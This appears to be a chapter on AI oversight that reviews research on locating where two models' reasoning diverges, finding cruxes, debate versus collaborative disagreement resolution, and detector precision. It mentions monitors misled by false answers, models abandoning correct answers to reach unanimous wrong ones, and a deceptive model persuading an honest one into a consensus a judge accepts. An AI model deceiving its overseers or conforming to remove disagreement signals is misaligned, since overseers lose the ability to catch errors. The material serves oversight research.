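When two solutions take their steps in different orders, there may be no single earliest conflict. It then makes more sense to look for the conflict that the others depend on. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares people's opposing arguments about the risks of AI, labels divergences that depend on no others "root divergences". In the pump example, the conflict between 270 and 258 depends on the one between 9 hours and 8.6 hours, so the conflict over running time is the root.

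### Systems that examine only the disputed part

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reasoning Diverges*, built a system that follows much of this procedure. Several copies of one model answer a question that requires a chain of facts. If their answers differ, the system works as follows:

1. A model divides each solution into single claims, without changing its final answer.
2. A model reads the lists from the beginning and returns the first conflict it finds, with the number of the claim where that conflict appears in each solution. The numbers need not match.
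3. The copies debate only the part of each solution that leads up to the conflict.
4. A model proposes a replacement claim. A check accepts it only if it still addresses the question and its supporting quotations appear word for word in the source text.
5. The copies continue from the accepted claim, and the process repeats if they still disagree.

Gao and colleagues tested the new system with ten open models on four sets of questions. Average accuracy was 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points higher than with the best standard method; the standard methods included voting and debating whole solutions. The new system did better in 36 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. The check on proposed claims also helped. On questions where it had rejected at least one proposal, accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 48.4% when the system accepted every proposal.

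These figures measure final answers, so they don't show how often the system correctly finds the step where two solutions diverge. The system also doesn't judge whether the first conflict affects the answer. It could use a round of debate on a harmless detail, such as the number of hours in four days, if the two solutions gave different figures for it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats reasoning as a single chain, while a real argument may branch or draw on several lines of evidence.

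*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, which merges similar steps from several solutions into a tree. A new branch begins when a step's embedding is not close enough to any existing continuation. A judge then compares the branches at each fork, reading the shared steps before it and a few steps after it.

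AgentAuditor was about 3 percentage points more accurate on average than majority voting across four benchmarks and four ways of organising a group of AI agents. Majority voting always fails when most agents are wrong but at least one is right. In these cases, AgentAuditor recovered the right answer 65% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems and 82% of the time on a set of competition problems.

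A fork in this tree isn't necessarily a conflict. A1 and B1 could be on separate branches because of their wording, while "9 hours" and "8.6 hours" could merge because their embeddings are similar. Branches also never rejoin, so two solutions that take the same steps in a different order may look different to the end.

### When the methods differ

Sometimes few steps match because the solutions use different methods. Consider a third solution to the pump problem:

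> **Solution C.** The pump moves 60 cubic metres in 2 hours and 7.5 in 15 minutes. That makes 67.5 a day, or 270 over four days.

Solution C never gives a total running time, and Solution B never gives the water moved in a day, so the first matched steps that conflict are the final answers. A detector can still report that the solutions start from the same facts and end with different results, but an expert would have to review almost the whole argument.

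An overseer can shorten that stretch by asking each model for a quantity that only the other calculated. For example, Solution B's model could calculate how much water the pump moves in 15 minutes. With the figure of 0.15 hours it would get 4.5 cubic metres, which conflicts with the 7.5 in Solution C and points directly to the faulty conversion. (If it answers 7.5 instead, it has contradicted its own solution, which is also worth knowing.)

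Another option is to collect solutions that use several methods. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) does this for science problems with images. Experts confirmed that each reference solution was correct and used a distinct method, and the benchmark scores a model's solution against the reference that fits it best. An overseer has no confirmed references, but could ask both models to solve the problem by each method, then compare solutions that use the same one.

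If only the conclusions match, the detector should report that it found no common step, because forcing a match would produce false conflicts. *Why They Disagree* could not locate a divergence in some pairs of opposing arguments, and it excluded differences of emphasis and arguments about separate matters.

A difference in method is also weak evidence of conflict. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) tested on 600 cases whether differences in AI agents' reasoning predict disagreement among people. A detector that looked only for different reasoning caught 91.5% of the cases with high human disagreement, but only 34.7% of its flags were correct. On average, people disagreed least where the agents had reasoned differently but reached the same decision.

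### A signal inside the model

It may be possible to find the point of divergence without matching any text. As a model writes, it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*, tested whether these numbers reveal where correct and incorrect solutions part:

1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, wrote eight solutions to each problem in a benchmark called MATH500. The researchers kept the 84% of problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions.
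2. They divided each solution into overlapping spans of 100 tokens, starting a new span every 25 tokens and leaving out any that contained the final answer.
3. The model completed the solution 16 times from the end of each span. The share of correct completions served as a measure of how sound the reasoning was up to that point.
4. For each span of a correct solution, they found the distance to the most similar span of any incorrect one, and the reverse for incorrect solutions.

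The measure in the last step is the *Wasserstein distance*. It treats the hidden states in a span as a cloud of points, and gives the lowest cost of moving one cloud onto another. For two clouds with n points each,

W = min over all pairings of (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

where yᵢ is the point paired with xᵢ. For example, the cheapest way to move the points 0 and 2 onto 1 and 5 is to pair 0 with 1 and 2 with 5, for an average cost of (1 + 3)/2, or 2.

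When both were averaged by position in the solution, the distance rose as the share of correct completions fell, with a rank correlation of −0.96. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because both quantities tend to drift as a solution gets longer. When Chen and colleagues compared spans at similar positions, the correlation was only −0.055 early in the solutions and −0.225 later.

Where the share of correct completions changed by at least one in 16 between neighbouring spans, the correlation between that change and the change in distance was −0.42. This is better evidence that hidden states respond to the place where reasoning goes wrong, but the correlation is too weak to identify the exact step.

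Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains when the distance should rise. It assumes a single point of divergence. Before that point, the hidden states of both solutions come from the same distributions, and afterwards they come from different ones. Let D be the true distance between the distributions after the divergence, and η a limit on the noise that comes from using a finite number of tokens. On average,

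distance before divergence ≤ η

distance after divergence ≥ D − η

The distance is therefore larger after the divergence whenever D is more than 2η. If D is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the average distance is at most 0.1 before the divergence and at least 0.4 after it. Real solutions may diverge, agree again after a correction, and then diverge again. An appendix extends the result to such cases, although a span that crosses a boundary gets an intermediate distance.

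This method is designed for training, where developers know which answers are correct and can use the distances to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.6 to 51.2. Replacing the Wasserstein distance with the cosine distance between the average hidden states of two spans made training slightly worse than using no distance.

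An overseer with two reports doesn't know which is correct and often can't access a commercial model's hidden states. Chen and colleagues use the most similar span from a whole group of solutions so that a valid but unusual method doesn't automatically count as different. Measuring the distance between just two solutions would also remove this safeguard.

### How well models find a wrong step

Most evidence on locating mistakes comes from tests that examine one solution at a time. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong. Under their strict grading, any step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, so B4 and B5 in the pump example would fail even though their multiplication is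 right.

Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as verifiers. Their score for finding the first error combines a verifier's accuracy on sound solutions, a, with its accuracy on faulty ones, b:

score = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that passes every solution is right about all the sound ones and none of the faulty ones, so it scores 0. The table gives scores, multiplied by 100, for five verifiers with two prompts. With one prompt, the verifier had to identify the first wrong step directly, and with the other it had to judge every step.

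| Verifier | Asked for the first error | Asked about every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 7.3 |

Weak verifiers failed mainly because they accepted almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, an older test with easier problems, so a good result on simple mathematics is weak evidence of how well a model can check difficult proofs. Letting a verifier reason for longer helped considerably, but taking a majority vote over many quick verdicts barely helped. These models are from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

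Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from more recent models by having GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 difficult physics questions. Physicists and a pair of debating AI models independently looked for the first false step, and the lead author settled the differences. Eight models then checked the solutions. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 4% of the sound ones without being given the correct answer. On average, the eight models identified the exact first error in only 26% of the faulty solutions.

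People also have trouble agreeing on the exact step. In a pilot for the same study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step it was in. They were within one step of each other 64% of the time. It may therefore be better for a detector to return a short stretch of reasoning than a single step. However, the monitors' mistakes were not mostly near misses. Accepting a flag one step away from the label raised their average score by 11 percentage points, but it would have raised the score of randomly placed flags by 14.

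### When the judge knows the answer

Yeadon and colleagues also tried giving monitors the correct final answer. The monitors' average balanced accuracy, the mean of their accuracies on faulty and sound solutions, rose from 0.64 to 0.80. The share of first errors they located exactly rose less, from 26% to 38%, and more of their flags came after the true first error.

Most of the improvement came from comparing conclusions. The share of errors the monitors caught rose by 30 percentage points for solutions with a wrong answer. It fell by 8 points for faulty solutions with a right answer, although the sample was too small to be sure of a decline. A program that only checked whether the final answer was right would have scored 0.89, higher than the monitors' average.

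The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false answers, presented as correct. When the false answer matched a faulty solution's conclusion, monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error without help. It passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the matching false answer, but in only 2 when given the true answer.

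The opposite change caused false alarms. When a false answer contradicted a sound solution, flags rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor identified a step in the middle of the solution as the error, rather than the conclusion, so it seemed to have found a mistake that wasn't there.

A judge that compares two solutions may be vulnerable in a similar way, because each solution's answer acts as a hint about the other. Different answers could lead it to blame a sound step, and matching answers could lead it to overlook a faulty one. The overseer could hide the final answers while the judge compares the steps. This might hurt the judge's performance, since monitors did slightly worse (0.61 against 0.64) in a related test that hid everything after the current step. But that test also required a separate verdict on each step, which gave the monitors more chances to raise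 a false alarm.

### Tracing an error to its source

A verifier that reads forward may notice a mistake only after it has affected later steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to trace such mistakes back with a method called PRO:

1. For each step, a model checks whether the problem and the earlier steps support it, and whether the next step can rest on it.
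2. If a step passes the check against what comes before but fails the check against what comes after, the model divides that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks it again.
3. A model lists up to five steps that may have introduced the error.
4. It rewrites each candidate and tests whether the repair removes the inconsistency.
5. It ranks the candidates using all of this evidence and chooses one.

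Wang and colleagues compared PRO with other methods, including GoV, which only checks forward. The ranges cover four language models:

| Test | First errors located by GoV | First errors located by PRO | Sound solutions accepted by GoV | Sound solutions accepted by PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 68–80% | 68–81% | 93–97% | 91–95% |
| Medical reasoning with planted errors | 12–34% | 27–42% | 59–88% | 49–87% |

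On school mathematics, the improvement was small, and one model showed none. On medical reasoning it was larger, at 8 to 15 percentage points, but PRO also rejected more sound solutions with every model. In an addition puzzle, PRO did better relative to GoV as the chain of sums got longer, scoring slightly below GoV on the smallest version but 57% against 47% on the largest. This fits the idea that tracing backwards helps most when an error has had more steps to spread.

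The parts of PRO seem to depend on one another. With one of the models, the full method located 68% of the errors in the school mathematics test. Removing only the final ranking cut this to 45%, but also removing the subdivision and the check against the next step brought it back up to 56%.

These tests label the first erroneous step, so they would count B2 as the right answer in the pump example, even though B3 caused the wrong total. PRO might also miss B3, because the next step is consistent with it. If 15 minutes were 0.15 hours, four days' running would come to 8.6 hours. Solution A reveals the problem because it reaches 9 hours without making the same conversion.

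A second solution therefore provides evidence that checking one solution alone does not. The repair test could also use a second solution. If changing 0.15 to 0.25 makes Solution B agree with Solution A, that step explains why they differed. The agreement doesn't prove that Solution A is right, because putting the wrong figure, 0.15, into Solution A would also make the two agree.

Results from single solutions are only a rough guide to how well a detector would compare two. Comparison may be easier, since the detector can notice that 9 and 8.6 differ without knowing which is correct. But it can also fail by matching the wrong steps or by treating a different method as a conflict. None of these error-finding tests measured how often a model finds the first step where two solutions diverge.

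### One answer, two arguments

Two solutions, like the two proofs that there are infinitely many primes, can reach the same answer even though one is faulty. If the pump question had asked for the nearest hundred cubic metres, Solutions A and B would both have answered 300. Gao and colleagues' system stops as soon as the answers agree, so it would never compare the running times.

This is not a rare situation. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer in Yeadon and colleagues' data, 24 contained a false step, or about one in six. Most of the errors did little damage:

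| Type of error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an abandoned approach, or corrected before the conclusion | 8 |
| In an additional claim that the answer did not need | 7 |
| In a calculation, but too small or too peripheral to change the answer | 7 |
| In the main argument for the answer | 2 |

One of the two serious cases involved a question about how many values of a physical quantity lie below 14. The model's argument wrongly treated two of the values as exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still correct. If another solution had calculated the two values separately, matching the steps would have revealed a conflict that didn't appear in the final answers.

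As with those proofs, an overseer who plans to use the intermediate results elsewhere should compare the steps even when the answers agree.

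## Having the models find the point at issue

Matching two arguments step by step shows where they differ, but not which difference matters. The models might work this out themselves by reading each other's reports and looking for the *crux*, the disputed premise, step or subquestion that would resolve the whole disagreement if it were settled.

The first step where two answers diverge is not always the crux. If the dam reports first differ on the contractor's name, settling that would not change the advice about the reservoir. The crux may also be missing from the text, as when two models use the same figures but apply different risk thresholds without stating them.

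### The double-crux technique

The idea comes from a technique for people. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, runs workshops on reasoning and teaches a method called *double crux*. If one person believes A and another believes not-A, they look for a second statement, B, with three properties:

- They also disagree about B.
- The first person would give up A on learning that B is false.
- The second person would accept A on learning that B is true.

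In CFAR's example, the disputed claim A is that pupils should wear uniforms, and B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. Ideally, B is more concrete than A, so that somebody can check it.

In the dam example, A is the claim that the town should keep the reservoir full until May, and the obvious candidate for B is the claim that the spillway passes 400 cubic metres a second. The earlier test of swapping the disputed figure now has to run in both directions, with Report A's model given 250 and Report B's model given 400.

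| Who changes their advice | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Both models | The spillway's capacity is a double crux |
| Only Report A's model | Report B's model has another reason to lower the reservoir, perhaps the cracked wall |
| Only Report B's model | Report A's model has another reason to keep it full, perhaps the water the fields need |
| Neither model | The crux is elsewhere, perhaps in how much risk each model accepts |

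If both models change their advice, measuring the spillway should end the dispute. If only Report A's model does, the measurement will end the dispute only if the figure turns out to be 250.

If B implies A and not-B implies not-A, the two statements are equivalent, but only given everything else that both sides accept. The spillway's capacity determines what to do with the reservoir only because both models agree that the 1974 flood peaked at 310 and that the dam should withstand another like it. This answers a reader who commented on *Double Crux*, the LessWrong version of CFAR's essay, and objected that B can't explain anything because it is equivalent to A.

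There may also be no single crux. CFAR describes people who each have about eight reasons, any five of which would be enough to support their view, and advises them to say so and carry on. In *Double Crux*, the CFAR handbook's chapter on the technique, Sabien labels it "Preliminary/tentative".

### Can models name their own cruxes?

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether a model can predict where its own answers will disagree. GPT-5.4-nano wrote nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games. It then compared every pair of forecasts and listed the factual questions on which they disagreed. Separately, it read the scouting reports the forecasts were based on and predicted where the forecasts would disagree.

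Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each list, predicted and found, grouped those that meant the same, and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both lists. Only 13.4% did, compared with the 39.2% that would be expected from shuffling the labels at random, so the predicted cruxes tended to group separately from the found ones. For one game, the model predicted that the forecasts would disagree over whether free throws would be decisive, but they disagreed over whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better, but the share of mixed groups was still lower than with shuffled labels (18.8% against 25.1%).

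These were small models forecasting yes-or-no events, and Reber and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for reports and plans. Their score also does not distinguish cruxes that would have changed the forecast from those that would not. Still, the results favour comparing finished reports over asking a model beforehand what will be in dispute. Comparing only two reports may miss part of the dispute, since two forecasts of a game gave a median of 4 distinct cruxes and nine gave 28.

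Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measured how much a crux matters. They gave eight models 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. For each one, a model proposed a smaller question whose answer would arrive within a set 30 days and shed light on the larger one. The measure is *value of information*, the expected fall in uncertainty:

VOI = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀)

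Here p is the current probability of the larger event, q is the probability of a "yes" on the crux, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the event after a "yes" and a "no". H is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the reservoir needs lowering, and that a spillway measurement is equally likely to give 400 or 250. If those results would move the probability to 10% and 90% respectively, the measurement is worth 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. Learning the contractor's name would leave the probability at 50%, so it is worth 0 bits.

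Dai and colleagues estimated the average value of the cruxes from market prices just before and after each one was settled. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a random moment would have scored 0.007, and picking the best moment with hindsight 0.129. Small differences in wording had large effects on a crux's value. For a question about jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits, but the charges, four days later, moved it by only 0.002. Predicting which news will matter is probably harder than finding the crux of two finished reports, so these low scores may be a poor guide to how well models can compare reports.

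### Replacing debate with discussion

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two stronger models act as consultants to a weaker judge. Their procedure, *disagreement resolution*, works as follows:

1. Both consultants answer a multiple-choice question independently. The study keeps only questions on which they disagree and one of them is right.
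2. Each consultant reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists the conflicts, and decides who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and gives its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the consultants agree or have taken five turns.
5. The judge reads their positions and chooses an answer.

The exchange can end in a "truth consensus" (both consultants hold the right answer), an "agreement trap" (both hold the wrong one) or a "disagreement collapse" (they never agree). In the debate Jiang and colleagues used for comparison, both consultants had to defend their first answers for five rounds.

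The 620 questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy for the two pairs of consultants:

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed answers | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
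| Two separate arguments, no exchange | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant, without a judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two consultants was always right, so picking one at random would have scored 50%. Showing the judge two separate arguments beat debate, and for the first pair it also beat disagreement resolution. Always trusting the better consultant would have scored highest overall, although an overseer may not know which one is better.

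### Where the improvement came from

The judge rarely had to choose between different answers. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the consultants agreed in 607 of 619 completed discussions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of those. The method's accuracy therefore depends mostly on how often the consultant that was wrong adopted the other's answer. In more than a third of the discussions, one consultant started with the right answer but both ended with a wrong one. For GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, this happened in about six in ten discussions.

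The discussions did carry some information about the truth. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a sample in which each consultant started right about half the time, so always siding with the same consultant would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%. So the consultants moved towards the right answer more often than away from it.

It is less clear that finding the crux helped, because none of the experiments removed that step. Jiang and colleagues varied the sample, the strength of the judge, and how agreeable and persuasive the consultants were. They did not test consultants that could read each other's answers and switch without listing any conflicts, which would show how much of the gain comes from letting them agree. Nor did they test consultants that listed the conflicts but could not switch, which would show whether locating the dispute precisely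 helps a judge. They also prompted for "every concrete conflict", without asking which one would change the answer. Another commenter on *Double Crux* had a similar doubt about its use by people, suggesting that the technique may work mainly because it gives them something to do other than try to win.

Much of the gain over debate probably comes from allowing the models to agree. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its recorded moves, and 36% of its moves were from a right answer to a wrong one.

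The consultants' stated confidence would not have helped the judge spot such mistakes. Jiang and colleagues scored confidence by its squared distance from the outcome, counting "high" as 0.75. A consultant that always reports high confidence scores 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6's averages were about 0.07 and 0.54, so it nearly always reported high confidence, whether it was right or wrong.

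Two further limits matter to an overseer. Stronger judges did about three percentage points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues assume the consultants are honest. If a deceptive model persuaded an honest one to agree with it, a judge that accepts nearly every consensus would accept theirs too.

### The case for fixed positions

The original argument for debate, as Jiang and colleagues summarise it, is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An opponent that cannot concede has a reason to look for the weakest step in an argument, which a cooperative partner might let pass, and the judge then has to check only that step. But a model that cannot concede may also argue persuasively for an answer it would otherwise have abandoned, and a weak judge may not notice.

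Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate in which one model proposes an answer and a critic chooses whether to agree or disagree with it, instead of being assigned a side. Neither can change sides afterwards. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles to compare this with a baseline in which only the proposer argues. They scored judges by averaging their F1 on correct answers and their F1 on incorrect ones.

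The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no clear difference for the other two. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In one of the other two, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Instead, it tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

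This may help explain why debate did so badly in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. The judges answered only about 20% of the questions correctly on their own, so they may have been unable to check the arguments they read.

Nearly all of the critic's benefit came from its opening statement. For the successful pairings, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. A good opening gives the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails. An overseer can get that from a single critique, without asking either model to concede.

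*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) also bases acceptance on checks instead of agreement. One model defends a fixed claim while a person tests small parts of it. For example, if a conference schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks at least one, checking one at random exposes a fault at least 5% of the time. Many such checks can still miss a rare fault, as random tests of programs can. In simulations where a second model did the checking, answers accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

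### When agreement removes the warning

An overseer who uses disagreement to decide what to check loses that signal once the models converge. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven different models judge whether computer programs were correct, first separately and then after seeing one another's verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, one exchange raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. At least one model had dissented on about two-thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts before the exchange, but after three rounds every wrong verdict was unanimous.

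Persuasion explains little of this change. Asking the models to look again, without showing them any other verdicts, produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. Showing them the other verdicts without the reasons produced 91.5% of it. Simply asking models to reconsider can therefore remove a disagreement that an overseer needed to see. The exact figures may not hold for harder cases, because Shu had to leave out unusable responses, which were more common for programs on which the models had disagreed.

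*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate among three copies of a model with letting each copy reconsider alone. Across three models, debate made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common. Batra and colleagues also made the models choose an option after reading the other answers but before writing any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, this early choice matched the final answer in 65.4% of the cases where the model changed its answer in debate, compared with 22.3% of the cases where it changed its answer alone. A model may therefore settle on an answer before it names the crux that "convinced" it.

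The pressure to agree also depends on how the agents are set up. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), changing only the relationships between agents raised the share of disputed questions that ended in a shared wrong answer from 11.2% to 32.0%. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns against ending a debate as soon as the agents agree, because under that rule a unanimous mistake never reaches a person.

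### Recording the first answers

Discussion can still be useful if the overseer saves the first answers before it begins. CFAR gives people similar advice, which is to write down their own answers and look for their own cruxes before hearing anybody else's. For two reports, the order could be:

1. Save both reports before either model sees the other's or gets a request to reconsider.
2. Compare the reports and record the conflicts.
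3. Let each model read the other's report, name the crux, and state what evidence would change its advice.
4. If a model changes its answer, record its reason, and keep the conflict open until somebody has checked that reason.

*The Consistency Illusion* (2026) tested a rule like the one in step 4, under which an agent must name a ground for an answer before adopting it. The rule prevented agents from switching answers without giving any reasoning. It also left fewer questions without a majority answer. In one dataset, 15.2% of the questions had none after one round of ordinary debate, compared with 0.4% under the rule.

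Suppose Report A's model reads Report B and changes its figure for the spillway from 400 to 250. If it explains that 400 came from the original plans and 250 from a later measurement, the overseer can look up both documents. If it writes only that Report B is more convincing, the reports now agree, but the town has no better evidence of how much water the spillway can pass.

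## What a detected conflict tells an overseer

The town in the dam example might be able to pay an engineer for a few hours, but not for a full review of two thirty-page reports. An obvious plan is to send the engineer to the points on which the reports conflict. The argument for this plan has four premises:

1. When a detector reports a conflict, there is one.
2. When there is a conflict, at least one of the reports is wrong.
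3. Errors usually produce conflicts, so the engineer won't miss many by skipping everything else.
4. The engineer can settle the disputed point.

If either of the first two is false, the engineer wastes time. If the third is false, errors get through unreviewed. If the fourth is false, the town learns that it has a problem but not which report to believe.

### How often a flag is right

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiCollide, a test built from 955 facts in Wikipedia. For each fact, a system has to decide whether anything else in the encyclopedia contradicts it. People had judged 331 of the facts to be contradicted. The best automated system, an AI agent called CLAIRE that searches for evidence and looks up unfamiliar terms, had an AUROC of 75.1%, compared with 73.0% and 72.2%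 for two simpler systems.

The test is harder than comparing two reports, because the system has to search all of Wikipedia for the conflicting claim. The researchers had also removed facts for which a first search found nothing suspicious, so the remaining consistent facts were difficult. But the annotators saw CLAIRE's findings while they worked, which may have biased their labels in its favour.

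Many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from comparing statements about different things, a problem also seen in RefNLI. All the systems confused people or places that share a name. CLAIRE also flagged rounded numbers, translated titles, facts about different dates, and pairs of statements that reported different people's conflicting beliefs.

These systems used GPT-4o, but newer models also raise many false alarms. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find contradictions in the privacy policies of ten popular apps. Across both models and two prompts, only 18 of 120 flags were right. With a minimal prompt, GPT-5.2 raised 44 flags, of which 4 were right. With a prompt that defined "contradiction", 5 of its 19 flags were right. The definition removed about two-thirds of GPT-5.2's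 false alarms without reducing the number of correct flags. One of the removed false alarms was about WhatsApp's policy, which names an Irish company as the service provider for European users but gives an American company's address for privacy questions.

No single prompt or model found most of the contradictions. Of the 18 that Aryal and colleagues confirmed, 15 were each found by only one of the four combinations of model and prompt. An overseer could run several combinations and pool the flags, but the pool would also include the false alarms from every combination.

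### Why rare conflicts produce many false alarms

Privacy policies probably contain few real contradictions, which makes low precision hard to avoid. If π is the share of pairs that really conflict, r is the detector's recall and f is its false-alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 pairs of claims, of which 20 conflict. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate finds 18 of the conflicts but also wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 pairs. The table compares it with three other detectors. The last row uses the rates that *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports for GPT-4o on documents that may contain one self-contradiction.

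| Recall | False-alarm rate | Real conflicts flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 90% | 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 79% | 30% | 16 | 291 | 5% |

Raising recall to 100% barely improves precision, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% more than doubles it, so a developer with limited time should usually reduce false alarms first.

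A precision of 27% may still be good enough. An engineer who checked only the flagged pairs would find a conflict in about one of every four, compared with one in 50 if they checked pairs at random. They would read 67 pairs instead of 1,000 and miss two conflicts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those two conflicts are about.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these conflicted with something else in the encyclopedia, a precision of 52%. The false-alarm rate was only about 3%, much better than one might expect from CLAIRE's AUROC of 75.1% on WikiCollide. This is probably because most random facts are easy to clear, whereas WikiCollide consists of facts that had already looked suspicious. A detector's score on a difficult benchmark can therefore understate how useful it is in practice.

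### Testing a detector with planted differences

An overseer needs to know the detector's recall and false-alarm rate on reports like the ones it will compare. Real reports have no answer key, but a tester can create one:

1. Choose several reports on the subject, and make two copies of each.
2. Reword both copies. Change the order, the rounding and the level of detail, but not the meaning.
3. Plant a conflict in one of the copies and record where it is. For example, change a figure, reverse a recommendation, or add two sentences that contradict the original only when read together.
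4. Have the detector compare each copy with the original report.
5. Count a planted conflict as found only if the detector points to the right passages. Count any flag on the other copy as a false alarm.

The copy with the conflict has to be reworded too. Otherwise a program that flagged any changed sentence would find every planted conflict.

Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, ran a similar test on contradictions within single documents. He planted 16 contradictions between distant sections of four long contracts and specifications, and made copies without them. In one contract, one clause sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore and another sends disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo. Nine of the ten model configurations missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions when they read the whole document. The tenth, the older Llama 3.3, missed nearly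 all of them.

The same nine models missed between 74% and 100% of the contradictions when five agents each read a different part of the document and a final report combined their reviews. Fukui later discovered that the instructions had given the agents the wrong section names. He corrected the names for two documents and repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, which found 87.5% of the contradictions when it read the whole document and 15.0% when the work was divided. A conflict detector that gives each agent a few pages of two long reports could miss conflicts in the same way, unless some agent sees both sides of each one.

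Fukui's clean copies show why a test needs both kinds of copy. With the work divided, newer versions of Claude missed fewer contradictions than older ones, but false alarms on the clean documents rose from 1.0% to 9.4%. Fukui concludes that the newer versions mainly needed less evidence before reporting a problem. A test with only planted conflicts would have made this look like a pure improvement. (His clean copies contained no planted rewordings, so they don't show how often a change of wording causes a false alarm.)

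The original reports may also contain differences that a tester didn't plant. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) plants contradictions in software documentation, but first removes release notes and similar files, because these disagree with the current documentation by design. If they stayed in, the scoring would count correctly flagging one of these disagreements as a false alarm.

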